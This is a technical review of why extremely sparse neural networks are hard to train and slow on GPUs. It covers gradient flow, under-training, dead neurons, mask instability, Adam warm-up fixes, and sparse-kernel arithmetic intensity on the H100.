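Good initialization doesn't keep gradients large throughout training. Evci and colleagues measured gradient flow, the squared length of the gradient vector, which approximates how much a small step would reduce the loss. Gradient flow was low in sparse networks during training, even with batch normalization. RigL, which adds connections where the gradient is largest, raised gradient flow considerably at each mask update, especially in the first half of training. Adding random connections raised it less. Evci and colleagues conclude that stronger gradients early in training may be the key to training sparse networks.

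A control experiment in the same paper makes me doubt this. It inverted RigL's rule to add the connections with the smallest gradients, which did not improve gradient flow. On ResNet-50, accuracy fell only from 74.4% to 73.8%, still above the roughly 72.7% from adding connections at random and the 70.6% from a fixed mask. Changing the mask clearly helps, but most of the benefit does not seem to depend on stronger gradients.

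In *Keep the Gradients Flowing*, Tessera, Hooker and Rosman (2021) isolate the effect of sparsity by comparing sparse and dense networks with the same number of active weights in every layer. They trained more than 10,000 small feed-forward image classifiers. Batch normalization helped the sparse networks more than the dense ones, which suggests that unstable gradients hinder sparse networks more. Swish, a smooth alternative to the ReLU activation function, improved gradient flow and looked promising with adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

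One proposed measure of gradient flow improves on earlier ones by ignoring inactive weights and giving each layer equal influence. Its rank correlation with test loss in sparse networks was still between 0.36 and 0.45, where 1 would be perfect agreement. So gradient flow is a useful diagnostic, but it leaves much of the variation in performance unexplained.

### Sparse networks need longer training

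Much of the accuracy gap between sparse and dense networks may be due to under-training. Kuznedelev and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for different numbers of epochs with AC/DC, a method that alternates between training a sparse subset of the weights and training all of them. The dense network was most accurate after 88 epochs and then began to overfit. Networks that kept 20% or 10% of their weights did best after 250 epochs, and those that kept 5% or 2% were still improving at 500 epochs, the longest run. After 100 epochs, a network with 5% of its weights had about the same training loss as a dense network after 24.

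With a newer training recipe and longer runs, much of the accuracy loss disappeared. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each sparse network lost relative to a dense network trained for the normal length with a similar recipe.

| Density | AC/DC, normal length | AC/DC with the newer recipe | Length of the newer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 5 times normal |
| 0.05 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 10 times normal |
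| 0.02 | 8.4 | 4.7 | 10 times normal |

A drop in accuracy after a normal-length run is therefore weak evidence about what a sparse network can express. Longer training raises accuracy, but each further gain needs far more compute. RigL networks at a density of 0.01 reached 61.9% accuracy after 5 times the normal training, 63.9% after 10 times, 66.9% after 50 times and 68.5% after 100 times, and none of these figures marks the limit of what the network can express.

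Longer training can also cause overfitting when data are scarce. When the same researchers fine-tuned a language model at a density of 0.1 on small datasets, the usual two or three epochs were often too few, but more training could push the training loss to zero while validation accuracy fell sharply. The best length ranged from two to seven epochs, depending on the task.

Gao and colleagues found that training on more tokens lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so it didn't improve the trade-off between capability and interpretability. Under-training may explain part of their models' high loss, but more training alone is unlikely to make the models both more capable and easier to interpret.

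### A flatter landscape with barriers

Kuznedelev and colleagues found that sharpness decreased with sparsity, and that every sparse training method they tested ended at a flatter point than dense training did. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and measures how strongly the loss curves in the direction where it curves most. This finding complicates the idea that sparsity makes the loss landscape rougher. Sharpness also increased with the length of the run.

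Both trends fit under-training. Long runs reach sharper minima, so a sparse network may stop in a flatter region because it hasn't trained long enough. Part of the effect could also be purely mathematical. If the calculation includes only the active weights, it removes rows and columns from the Hessian, which cannot increase the largest eigenvalue at a given point. Low sharpness therefore doesn't mean a sparse network is easy to train.

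Over longer distances, the loss landscape looks less smooth. Kuznedelev and colleagues saved a network with a density of 0.05 every 100 epochs of a 1,000-epoch run and measured the loss along straight lines between successive versions. Every line crossed a barrier, and the barriers grew as training went on. They conclude that reaching an accurate sparse network requires overcoming many barriers.

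But training did not necessarily climb these barriers, since it doesn't follow straight lines and AC/DC regularly makes all the weights available. Successive versions also have different masks, so a network halfway between them mixes two sets of connections, each at reduced strength. Together with the Bézier experiment, these results suggest regions that are locally smooth but hard to move between without extra connections. The evidence comes from image classifiers at densities of 0.02 or higher, so it may not apply to a language model at a density of 1/1000.

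### Dead neurons

Extreme sparsity can also remove neurons from the network. Under a random mask, a fraction of about $e^{-c}$ of neurons have no input, where $c$ is the mean fan-in. This is about 13% when the mean is 2, the same as for random gates, and about 2% when it is 4. If outgoing connections follow the same distribution, about a quarter of neurons have no inputs or no outputs when the mean is 2. Top-k masks aren't random, so these figures only indicate the scale of the problem.

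Whether a neuron can recover depends on which connections it has lost. A connection's gradient is the sending neuron's output multiplied by the loss's sensitivity to the receiving neuron. A neuron with no incoming connections and no bias always outputs zero, so its outgoing connections get no gradient. A neuron with no outgoing connections doesn't affect the loss, so its incoming connections get no gradient.

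| Active connections | Gradient for absent inputs | Gradient for absent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Only outputs | Yes | No |
| Only inputs | No | Yes |
| None | No | No |

A neuron that has lost only its inputs or only its outputs can still regrow them, but its remaining weights get no gradient. Weight decay shrinks those weights until top-k masking removes them too, leaving the neuron permanently dead. Losing all inputs is probably more serious in Gao and colleagues' models, because their activation constraint passes on only the largest quarter of values, which will almost never include the output of a neuron stuck at zero. When that output is blocked, no gradient reaches the neuron's absent inputs either.

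Kuznedelev and colleagues observed this kind of permanent loss in ResNet-50, where whole feature maps went to zero. At a density of 0.05, the average share of lost feature maps was 9% after 100 epochs and 17% after 1,000. At 0.02, it was 24% and 28%, and in one late layer it reached 97%. Because these maps received no gradient, they stayed at zero even in AC/DC's dense phases, when the mask no longer held them there.

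Stronger weight decay kept more weights at zero in the dense phases, but an intermediate decay gave the best network. Accuracy was 70.5% with a decay of $10^{-6}$, 74.9% with $10^{-4}$ and 68.6% with $10^{-3}$. Leaving some weights at zero may even help, because a limited number of connections can do more if training concentrates them on fewer neurons.

Gao and colleagues require each neuron to keep at least four nonzero weights, even though this increases the loss. The requirement's effect on interpretability was unclear. They suspect that it keeps irrelevant neurons alive, which could make a random sample of neurons look less interpretable.

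Guaranteeing every neuron a minimum number of inputs can take up a large share of a sparse network's connections. If neurons average eight inputs, a minimum of four commits half of all connections in advance. At a density of 1/1000, a neuron that reads 2,048 channels averages only about two inputs, so the same minimum would require almost twice the intended density. The sparsest models must therefore be wider, exceed their nominal density or relax the minimum.

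Even with the floor, Gao and colleagues report many dead neurons, which waste training compute. They hope that better reinitialization methods will help. A program could, for example, give a dead neuron new incoming and outgoing weights together, since neither kind receives a gradient without the other. The new weights would also need protection from the next masking step, which would otherwise remove small ones immediately.

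Results from AC/DC suggest that Gao and colleagues are right to want more efficient exploration of masks. AC/DC's masks changed more during training than those of RigL or gradual pruning, and it was the most accurate of the three, but it also used more compute, which may explain part of its advantage. AC/DC was nearly as accurate when its dense phases were only partly dense. For a target density of 0.05, using a density of 0.2 in those phases gave 74.4% accuracy, compared with 74.8% using all the weights. A sparse model may therefore be able to escape a bad solution with only a few times its usual number of connections, although this has yet to be shown at a density of 1/1000.

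## Loss spikes and other instabilities

Instability appears during the run and is a separate problem from converging smoothly to a poor solution. The loss may rise suddenly and then recover, which is called a loss spike, or rise and never recover, which is called divergence. Sparse training adds another form of instability, in which weights keep entering and leaving the mask. This can be hard to see on a loss curve because the loss may keep falling, only more slowly.

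Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Transformer Pre-training with 2:4 Sparsity*, measure how quickly the mask changes with the flip rate, the fraction of mask entries that change in one step. Their models use 2:4 sparsity, in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, a pattern that some GPUs can use to compute faster. They argue that in a healthy run the flip rate rises at first, while the network explores different connections, and then fades to zero. Dense training follows the same curve if we compute the mask at each step without applying it.

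Flip rates at different densities aren't directly comparable. At a density of 0.5, a flip rate of 6% means 6% of the active connections are replaced at every step. At a density of 1/1000, the same turnover gives a flip rate of only 0.012%.

### How masking makes the loss jump

Hu, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *S-STE*, trace mask instability to a discontinuity. Suppose masking keeps only the larger of two weights and sets the other to zero. The stored weights (1, 0.999) become (1, 0), while (0.999, 1) become (0, 1). Changing each stored weight by 0.001 therefore changes each weight the network uses by 1. The gradient does not reflect this jump because it measures only the effect of changes that leave the mask the same.

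Their experiments use a straight-through method. The program stores a dense set of weights, runs the network with a masked copy, and applies the copy's gradient to all the stored weights, including those the mask removed. To exclude noise from random batches, they trained GPT-2 models on a small fixed dataset. With a small enough learning rate, a dense model's loss should then fall at every step, but the sparse model's loss often did not. The decrease in loss was also often smaller than the decrease predicted from the gradient, especially when the predicted decrease was large.

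To find out whether the mask was responsible, Hu and colleagues computed the loss after each update with both the new mask and the old one. The loss mostly fell with the old mask but frequently rose with the new one, and it was very often higher with the new mask than with the old.

The jumps should be smaller under Gao and colleagues' top-k masking, which resets masked weights to zero instead of storing them. A returning weight's value comes entirely from one Adam update, so its magnitude is at most about 1.17 times the learning rate, and the weight it displaces is no larger after its own update. In the straight-through method, masked weights can grow for thousands of steps, so one large weight can replace another in a single step.

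This limit applies only while $k$ is fixed. During annealing, top-k masking also removes weights without replacing them, and these weights can be much larger than one update. Linear annealing removes most of the remaining connections at the very end, just as the learning rate peaks. If masking causes loss spikes in these models, they probably occur most often at this point.

### Masks that flip back and forth

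A problem with two weights shows how a mask can oscillate forever. Hu and colleagues minimize $(w_1-w_2)^2$ by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.25, starting from (0.2, 0.1). Dense training reaches (0.15, 0.15), where the loss is zero, in one step. If only one weight may be nonzero, the best solution is to set both to zero, but the straight-through method never finds it:

1. The mask keeps the first weight, so the network uses (0.2, 0). The loss is 0.04 and the gradient is (0.4, −0.4).
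2. The update changes the stored weights to (0.1, 0.2).
3. The mask now keeps the second weight, so the network uses (0, 0.2). The loss is still 0.04 and the gradient is (−0.4, 0.4).
4. The update returns the stored weights to (0.2, 0.1), and the cycle repeats.

Top-k masking with plain gradient descent solves the same problem. Starting from (0.2, 0), the update gives (0.1, 0.1), masking keeps one of the two weights, and the loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01. The loss then keeps falling fourfold at every step. With a learning rate between 0.25 and 0.5, the mask flips at every step but the loss still falls each time, so flipping is not harmful in itself. The straight-through version fails because the masked weight keeps a stored value that the forward pass never used.

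In real transformers trained with the straight-through method, the flip rate can stay at 6% throughout training. Hu and colleagues, in the earlier of the two papers, attribute this partly to "dilemma points", where two possible masks for a small block of weights have almost equal total magnitude. The blocks that flipped most often tended to have the smallest difference between their two best masks.

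A common remedy is an additional decay that pulls masked weights towards zero, so that they stop competing with active ones. On a translation task, a dense transformer scored 26.15 BLEU. The sparse version scored 24.98 without the decay, 25.94 with the best decay strength and 25.62 with the strongest one tested. Reducing how often weights switched between masked and active helped a lot, but reducing it too much prevented the network from exploring other masks.

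In a BERT language model, adding the decay to the gradients reduced the flip rate, but applying it directly to the weights did not. Adam divides each gradient by $\sqrt{v}+\epsilon$, so decay added to the gradients acts more strongly on weights with small gradients, which helps to break ties. The best decay strength ranged from $10^{-6}$ to $2\times10^{-3}$ across models, so it needs tuning for each one.

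It isn't clear that near-ties cause much harm at extreme sparsity. Gao and colleagues tried approximate versions of top-k selection, which sometimes choose wrongly between nearly equal weights near the threshold. Their models did not seem especially sensitive to these errors during training, as long as the last few steps used exact selection.

### Replacing abrupt masking with gradual changes

S-STE removes the discontinuity with soft thresholding. In each group of four weights, it keeps the two largest in magnitude and shrinks both by the magnitude of the third largest. In a simpler case that keeps one weight out of two, (1, 0.999) becomes (0.001, 0) and (0.999, 1) becomes (0, 0.001), so the active weight changes when both outputs are close to zero. To compensate for the shrinkage, S-STE multiplies each sparse matrix by a constant $\beta$, chosen at the start of training to bring it as close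 as possible to the dense one. Recalculating $\beta$ during training made it grow and raised the flip rate.

With this change, the flip rate closely followed that of dense training. A small image classifier reached 77.7% accuracy with ordinary masking, 78.8% with S-STE and 79.9% with dense training. In a short run, a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters reached a loss of 3.474 with ordinary masking plus decay, 3.433 with S-STE and 3.395 with dense training. In both cases, S-STE closed about half of the gap between masking and dense training.

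The advantage did not always last in full training runs. A GPT-2 model with 350 million parameters reached a loss of 2.713 with S-STE and 2.690 with ordinary masking plus decay. The S-STE run also used lower-precision arithmetic and sparser gradients, which may explain the difference. Still, the result weakens the case that discontinuity causes most of the performance lost to sparsity.

Soft thresholding would be less attractive at a density of 1/1000. If the stored weights followed a Gaussian distribution, subtracting the largest discarded magnitude would remove about 93% of the average surviving weight, and the best $\beta$ would be nearly 8. Masking would still be continuous, but a small change in a stored weight would change the active weight nearly eight times as much. Hu and colleagues found that a larger $\beta$ usually means a higher flip rate.

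*CAST* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids masking during training. The method starts from a trained dense model and runs it with all its weights. Every 10 steps, it selects the weights that the 2:4 pattern would remove and pushes them towards zero by a fixed amount regardless of their size, as an L1 penalty does. This push gradually replaces the loss gradient for those weights. By the end of training, they are so close to zero that deleting them barely changes the model.

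In a random sample of weights, masks settled later with SR-STE, a straight-through method that decays masked weights in proportion to their size, than with CAST. The last mask change came on average 47% of the way through training with SR-STE and 17% with CAST. With SR-STE, weights had an average magnitude of 0.006 when their masks changed, compared with 0.095 for active weights in general, so most flips exchanged weights too small to matter much. With CAST, the average was 0.106 at a mask change and 0.142 for active weights, so its mask changes involved weights of substantial size.

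On LLaMA2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters and a perplexity of 5.12, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Training tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Prune once, then train with a fixed mask | 10 billion | 5.78 |
| SR-STE | 10 billion | 5.74 |
| CAST | 7.5 billion | 5.58 |
| CAST, longer run | 40 billion | 5.21 |

Continually changing the mask with SR-STE gained only 0.04 over keeping it fixed. CAST did better, but it also trains the sparse model to match the original dense model's predictions and rescales the sparse model's weights, so continuity may not explain all of the improvement.

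Extreme sparsity also makes it harder to delete the masked weights at the end without harming the model. Suppose a neuron has 2,048 inputs of similar size and each masked weight has shrunk to 1% of a typical active weight. If the weights have random signs and half of them are active, the masked weights contribute about 1% as much as the active ones. If only two are active, the other 2,046 contribute about 32% as much, and deleting them would change the neuron's output considerably. CAST would need to shrink masked weights much further before it could safely produce such a sparse model.

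### The cold start of regrown weights

In dynamic sparse training, a loss spike can occur even when changing the mask does not immediately change the network's output. Xiao and colleagues developed SMET in response to loss spikes, which they investigated in a language model with 240 million parameters at a density of 0.25. Dropping connections without growing new ones caused no spike. Growing new connections did, but keeping their earlier Adam moments greatly reduced or eliminated the spikes. This suggests that the spikes come from how the optimizer treats new weights rather than from the removal of old ones.

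Adam's moments start at zero, so they underestimate the gradient at first. Adam normally corrects for this by dividing $m$ by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $v$ by $1-\beta_2^t$, where $t$ counts the steps since training began. For a weight that regrows late in training, $t$ is already large and both divisors are close to 1, even though the weight's own moments have just restarted at zero. After its first gradient $g$,

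$$m=(1-\beta_1)\,g,\qquad v=(1-\beta_2)\,g^2,$$

and, ignoring $\epsilon$, the size of the first step is

$$\eta\,\frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}.$$

With the common settings $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, a new connection's first update is $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}$, or 3.2, times the learning rate. With Gao and colleagues' $\beta_2=0.95$, it is only 0.45 times the learning rate. The size of the gradient cancels out, so a new connection with a tiny gradient moves as far as an important one.

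The second average causes the problem because it warms up much more slowly than the first when $\beta_2=0.999$. If the gradient stays constant after regrowth, $m$ approaches its full value within a few dozen steps while $v$ is still far too small, so the steps keep growing for a while. They have these sizes, in multiples of the learning rate:

| Steps since regrowth | $\beta_2=0.999$ | $\beta_2=0.95$ |
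|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 1.03 |
| 20 | 6.2 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.00 |

A settled weight usually takes much smaller steps, because its gradients vary in sign and partly cancel in $m$ but not in $v$. If the gradients are pure noise, its typical step is about 0.23 times the learning rate, from $\sqrt{(1-\beta_1)/(1+\beta_1)}$. A regrown weight's first step is about 14 times as large as that when $\beta_2=0.999$, but only twice as large when $\beta_2=0.95$. Lowering $\beta_2$ might therefore prevent much of the cold start, though the experiments above all used 0.999.

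The spikes grew when more connections changed at once, when updates were less frequent, and when the model was larger. Experiments on smaller models may therefore understate the problem.

### SMET's warm-up and its results

SMET gives every regrown weight its own step count, which restarts Adam's bias correction and limits the weight's first step to about the learning rate. It also raises the weight's learning rate linearly over 10 steps, so the first step is about a tenth of that. Longer warm-ups gave no further benefit. Because these limits make updates more conservative, SMET combines them with the $1/\sqrt{d}$ increase in the overall learning rate for sparser models.

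The table shows perplexity for a model with 350 million parameters, trained on 2.6 billion tokens of web text. SMET replaces connections at random, as SET does, so each of the two columns that add a single change to SET isolates the effect of that change.

| Density | Fixed mask | RigL | SET | SET with warm-up | SET with a higher learning rate | SMET (both changes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
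| 0.5 | 22.90 | 25.75 | 24.71 | 22.52 | 24.79 | 21.61 |
| 0.3 | 23.55 | 27.83 | 26.38 | 24.08 | 25.05 | 22.93 |
| 0.2 | 25.40 | 28.85 | 27.87 | 25.59 | 26.53 | 23.93 |
| 0.1 | 27.44 | 29.90 | 28.96 | 27.67 | 28.20 | 25.85 |

SET and RigL did worse than a fixed mask. In the earlier image experiments they did much better than one, so here instability seems to have outweighed the benefit of finding better connections. Warm-up removed most of this shortfall, but on its own it beat the fixed mask only at a density of 0.5. The rest of SMET's lead came from combining warm-up with the higher learning rate. The fixed-mask runs apparently kept the ordinary learning rate, so the table doesn't show how much of SMET's advantage over them comes from moving connections.

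Xiao and colleagues found similar improvements with a different architecture, a 600-million-parameter Qwen model. At a density of 0.125, perplexity was 21.80 with SMET, 23.34 with a fixed mask and 24.23 with SET. In their main comparison, for which they give no density, the largest SMET model (1 billion parameters) had a perplexity of 15.61, compared with 15.56 for a dense model. The gap between sparse and dense models also narrowed as model size increased. These results are encouraging for moderate sparsity, but the lowest density tested was 0.1, and the embeddings and output layer stayed dense.

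### Clipping, warmup and a large epsilon

Gao and colleagues report that clipping the gradient to a root-mean-square of 1 is essential for stable training of their models. They tested this by removing clipping from models of several widths but don't explain why clipping matters so much.

One likely reason is that an extreme gradient affects Adam's running average of squared gradients, $v$, for a long time. Suppose gradients are usually about 0.01 and one bad batch gives every weight a gradient of 100. Without clipping, $\sqrt{v}$ jumps to about 22 and takes about 210 steps to fall back to 0.1. Until then, normal gradients hardly move the weights, and zeroed weights have almost no chance of returning. With clipping, $\sqrt{v}$ rises only to about 0.22 and falls to 0.1 in about 30 steps.

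Learning-rate warmup over the first 1% of training was critical for stability at higher learning rates and substantially improved the best loss. A longer warmup helped slightly more. The 1% warmup can't directly stabilize the sparse phase, because with linear annealing over half of training, the density is still 0.98 when warmup ends. It probably helps mainly by keeping the nearly dense model stable at a base learning rate high enough for the sparse model later.

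The third unusual choice is Adam's large $\epsilon$ of 0.1. Gao and colleagues tested other values but give no reason for this one. With the default $\epsilon$, a constant gradient of any ordinary size moves a weight by about one learning rate per step. With $\epsilon=0.1$, a gradient of 1 moves it by 0.91 learning rates, but a gradient of 0.001 moves it by only 0.01. For gradients well below 0.1, the update is approximately $10\,\eta m$, so Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum.

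A large $\epsilon$ probably stabilizes the mask. With a tiny $\epsilon$, Adam would amplify even very weak gradients, and at a density of 1/1000 there are 999 absent connections for every active one. Many of them would receive updates of similar size without good reason, and random noise would partly determine which of them entered the mask. A large $\epsilon$ keeps connections with weak gradients near zero, but has the disadvantage of making the condition for regrowth stricter, as described earlier. Gao and colleagues measured how $\epsilon$ affects the loss, so we can't tell from their results whether it works by reducing flips.

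Their models avoid SMET's cold start by keeping the Adam moments of absent connections, which takes considerable memory. A returning weight therefore already has a gradient history, as in the experiment where Xiao and colleagues removed most of the spikes by preserving the moments. Gao and colleagues tried storing only the most important moments, but this made optimization noticeably worse unless they kept impractically many.

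Oversized first steps are unlikely to explain that failure, since $\beta_2=0.95$ and the large $\epsilon$ both keep first steps small. Discarding moments may instead make it too hard for connections to regrow. An absent connection with a steady gradient of 0.01 receives an update of 0.09 times the learning rate if Adam keeps its moments, but only 0.01 times the learning rate if they restart from zero at each step. Under top-k masking, that single update has to exceed the threshold, so a connection without stored moments would need a much larger gradient to return.

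## Why GPUs multiply dense matrices faster than sparse ones

Running a transformer consists mostly of multiplying weight matrices by activations. For one token, a layer multiplies its weight matrix $W$ by a single vector. For a batch, the vectors become the columns of a matrix $X$, and the layer computes the matrix-matrix product $Y=WX$ (Tasou, Mpakos et al., 2025, *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*). If only one weight in 1000 is nonzero, this product needs a thousandth of the multiplications. A GPU loses most of that saving because it gets its speed from moving and multiplying regular blocks of numbers.

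### How a GPU multiplies dense matrices

Most of the figures below are for NVIDIA's H100, which has 80 GB of main memory and 132 processors. Each processor has its own small, fast on-chip memory, four tensor cores, and many ordinary cores, which NVIDIA calls CUDA cores. An ordinary core works on individual numbers. A tensor core's basic 16-bit instruction multiplies a 16×16 block by a 16×8 block, according to *S³* (2026). This one instruction performs 2,048 multiplications, and the H100 also has instructions for much larger blocks.

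A dense kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) divides $Y$ into tiles and gives each processor one tile at a time. The processor then works through $W$ and $X$ in steps:

1. A dedicated copying unit moves a tile of $W$ and the matching tile of $X$ from main memory to on-chip memory. Since the tiles are regular blocks, one thread can request a whole tile by giving its coordinates.
2. The tensor cores multiply the two tiles and add the result to a running total.
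3. Meanwhile, the copying unit fetches the next pair of tiles, so the tensor cores rarely have to wait.
4. After the last pair, the processor writes the finished tile of $Y$ to main memory.

In such kernels, some groups of threads only transfer data and others only multiply (*Hardware-Aware Features for CUTLASS Kernel Selection*, 2026). *AsyncSparse* (Liu, Pu and Zhang, 2026) cites measurements in which the H100's large-block instruction reached over 96% of the chip's peak of 989 teraflops (trillion operations per second), while the older, smaller instruction reached about 63%.

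Tiling also lets the processor use each number many times after loading it. Suppose it is computing a 128×256 tile of $Y$ and loads a 128×64 tile of $W$ and a 64×256 tile of $X$. It uses each weight 256 times and each activation 128 times, so it does about 2.1 million multiplications after loading 24,576 numbers.

### What scattered nonzeros break

The standard format for a sparse matrix, compressed sparse row, lists the nonzero values row by row, with the column number of each value and the position where each row starts. To compute one row of $Y$, a sparse kernel reads the column numbers, fetches the corresponding rows of $X$, multiplies them by the weights and adds the results. This avoids multiplying by zero, but the kernel can't use the dense pipeline.

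The first problem with sparse weights is that the GPU can't load the activations in bulk. The rows of $X$ that a neuron needs lie at scattered addresses, which the kernel can find only after reading the column numbers. The H100's copying unit cannot look up addresses in this way, so Liu and colleagues had all 128 threads in a group fetch the activations themselves, whereas one thread was enough in their kernel for regular blocks. Albakri (2025), in *A Novel Compiler Transformation for Fast Sparse Matrix Multiplication in GPUs*, adds that these addresses are unknown at compile time, which makes it hard for a compiler to plan for reuse or divide the work evenly.

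Sparsity also reduces the reuse of activations. In a tile with 128 rows, each activation is multiplied by 128 weights if the matrix is dense, but by an average of only 0.128 nonzero weights if a random mask has a density of 1/1000. About 88% of the activations then have no nonzero weights to multiply in the tile, so loading all of them wastes most of the transfer.

Rows of uneven length leave some processors idle while others finish. Gale, Zaharia and colleagues tested this in *Sparse GPU Kernels for Deep Learning* (2020) by running Sputnik, their kernel for ordinary cores, on a matrix with a density of 0.25. In the most uneven case, throughput fell to 47.5% of what the kernel achieved with rows of equal length. Processing the longest rows first and grouping rows of similar length brought it back to 96.5%. But long rows also help to spread the fixed overhead of starting each row, and reordering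 can't provide that benefit when the average neuron has only two inputs.

Storing the column numbers takes little memory at extreme sparsity. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* that at a density of 0.5, the column numbers can take as much space as the nonzero values, which cancels the saving from leaving out the zeros. At a density of 1/1000, however, the 4,200 or so nonzero weights of a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix occupy 17 KB, with 16 bits for each value and 16 for its column number, compared with 8.4 MB for the dense matrix. The problem at this density is that the GPU has to look up a column number before each fetch.

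### Arithmetic intensity

Arithmetic intensity is the number of arithmetic operations a kernel performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The corresponding ratio for a chip is its peak arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth. If a kernel's intensity is below this ratio, the cores spend time waiting for data, and faster arithmetic wouldn't make the kernel faster.

The H100 moves 3.35 terabytes per second to and from main memory. A kernel therefore needs about 295 operations per byte to keep the tensor cores busy at 989 teraflops. It needs only about 18 operations per byte to keep the ordinary cores busy at about 60 teraflops.

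Suppose that $W$ has $n$ rows and $n$ columns, that $X$ has $N$ columns, one for each token, and that a kernel moves every number only once. If values and column numbers take two bytes each and $d$ is the density, the intensities are

$$I_{\text{dense}}=\frac{2n^2N}{2n^2+4nN},\qquad I_{\text{sparse}}=\frac{2dn^2N}{4dn^2+4nN}.$$

The numerators count one multiplication and one addition for each weight and token. In the denominators, the first term is for the weights and the second is for the input and output activations. As $N$ grows, the dense intensity approaches $n/2$ and the sparse intensity approaches $dn/2$, which is half the average fan-in. For a width of 2,048 and a density of 1/1000, these limits are 1,024 and about 1. The dense intensity is high enough to keep the tensor cores busy, but the sparse intensity is too low even for the ordinary cores.

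Sparsity lowers arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory, because it reduces the arithmetic but not the activations. The chip still has to read every input that any neuron uses and write every output. A larger batch can't fix this, since the activations grow with it.

Tuteja, Götz and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern in *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Sparse Convolution*. In the image-model layer they analyse, the dense version has an arithmetic intensity of about 96, while the sparse version has 9.6 at a density of 0.1 and 1.9 at 0.02. The ordinary cores of NVIDIA's A100, the H100's predecessor, need an intensity of 9.75 to run at full speed, so memory traffic limits the sparse version at every density the paper considers.

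In practice, sparse kernels often run even slower than memory bandwidth allows. Tuteja and colleagues cite a profile of NVIDIA's sparse library on the A100, in which multiplying irregular matrices by a vector used only 2.9% to 11.3% of the memory bandwidth, compared with 68% to 74% for dense matrices. *Compression Trinity* (2026) notes that an algorithm must do more arithmetic per byte of memory traffic on the H100 than on the A100 before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

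### The break-even density

We can first ignore memory and compare only arithmetic. A dense kernel does all the multiplications at 989 teraflops, while a perfect sparse kernel on ordinary cores does a fraction $d$ of them at 60. The sparse kernel is faster if

$$\frac{d}{60}<\frac{1}{989},\qquad\text{or}\qquad d<0.061.$$

Because the sparse kernel performs only about a sixteenth as many operations per second as the dense one, nearly 94% of the weights must be zero before skipping zeros saves time. When only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the sparse kernel does a thousandth of the work but is only about 60 times as fast, not 1,000.

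Gao and colleagues, the source of the two throughput figures, found that sparse kernels on ordinary cores beat dense kernels on tensor cores only at densities below 0.01. If the dense kernel ran near its peak, the sparse kernel ran at about 10 teraflops at the break-even density, a sixth of what the ordinary cores can do. At that rate, it would be about 10 times faster than the dense kernel at a density of 0.001.

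*FlashSparse* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a higher hardware ratio, with tensor cores 30 times as fast as ordinary cores on the H100. This figure probably uses the doubled peak speed that tensor cores can reach on 2:4 patterns. The lower ratio is a fairer comparison for ordinary dense matrices.

Memory traffic lowers the maximum speedup much further for models as narrow as those of Gao and colleagues. With a width of 2,048 and a large batch, the dense kernel's arithmetic takes at least 8.5 nanoseconds per token. The sparse kernel's arithmetic takes 0.14 nanoseconds, but reading 2,048 inputs and writing 2,048 outputs takes 2.4 nanoseconds, so the sparse kernel can be at most 3.5 times as fast.

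The 3.5-fold limit grows in proportion to the matrix width and would reach 60-fold at a width of about 36,000. A kernel could also avoid the limit by keeping activations on the chip between layers. The H100's 50 MB shared cache can hold the inputs and outputs of about 6,000 tokens at a width of 2,048. So the limit isn't fundamental, but exceeding it requires more than a fast kernel for each separate multiplication.

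The arithmetic comparison looks worse for sparse models on the newer B200. *When and Why to Use TMA* (2026) reports that tensor-core throughput per processor roughly doubled from the H100, while the hardware that issues instructions for individual threads did not change. If ordinary arithmetic throughput per processor also stayed the same, tensor cores would be about 33 times as fast as ordinary cores. The break-even density would then fall to 0.03, and the largest arithmetic gain at a density of 1/1000 would fall to 30-fold.

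### Packing scattered weights onto tensor cores

A sparse kernel can also use tensor cores if it first packs the nonzero weights into blocks. The simplest way is to skip every block that contains only zeros, but even at extreme sparsity most large blocks contain at least one nonzero weight. The table shows how the remaining tensor-core work depends on the smallest unit the kernel can skip, for a random mask with density 1/1000.

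| Smallest unit the kernel can skip | Share containing a nonzero weight | Largest reduction in work |
|---|---|---|
| 64×64 block | 98% | None |
| 16×16 block | 23% | 4-fold |
| 64×1 column | 6.2% | 16-fold |
| 16×1 column | 1.6% | 63-fold |
| 8×1 column | 0.8% | 125-fold |
| Single weight | 0.1% | 1,000-fold |

Trained masks aren't random, and if their nonzero weights cluster on fewer neurons, more blocks would be empty. Still, the table shows why recent kernels skip short columns instead of square blocks.

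FlashSparse, the kernel from Shi and colleagues, divides the sparse matrix into windows of eight rows and skips every 8×1 column that is entirely zero. It then combines eight of the remaining columns into an 8×8 block, fetches the eight matching rows of $X$, and multiplies the two blocks on a tensor core.

Earlier kernels needed columns of 16, because the left-hand block in the relevant instruction has 16 rows. The right-hand block has only eight columns. FlashSparse uses the identity

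$$WX=(X^{\mathsf T}W^{\mathsf T})^{\mathsf T}$$

to put the sparse matrix on the right, so that its columns need to be only eight long. On matrices from graph data, this reduced the number of tensor-core instructions by an average of 43%. On an H100, it made the kernel 1.89 times as fast as an otherwise identical version with columns of 16.

At a density of 1/1000, almost every surviving 8×1 column holds a single nonzero weight, so about seven of every eight multiplications are by zero. *Libra* (2025) calls this severe underuse of the tensor cores and recommends ordinary cores for such columns. But an eighth of the tensor cores' 989-teraflop peak is 124 teraflops, about twice the peak of the ordinary cores, so the tensor cores should still be faster based on arithmetic alone.

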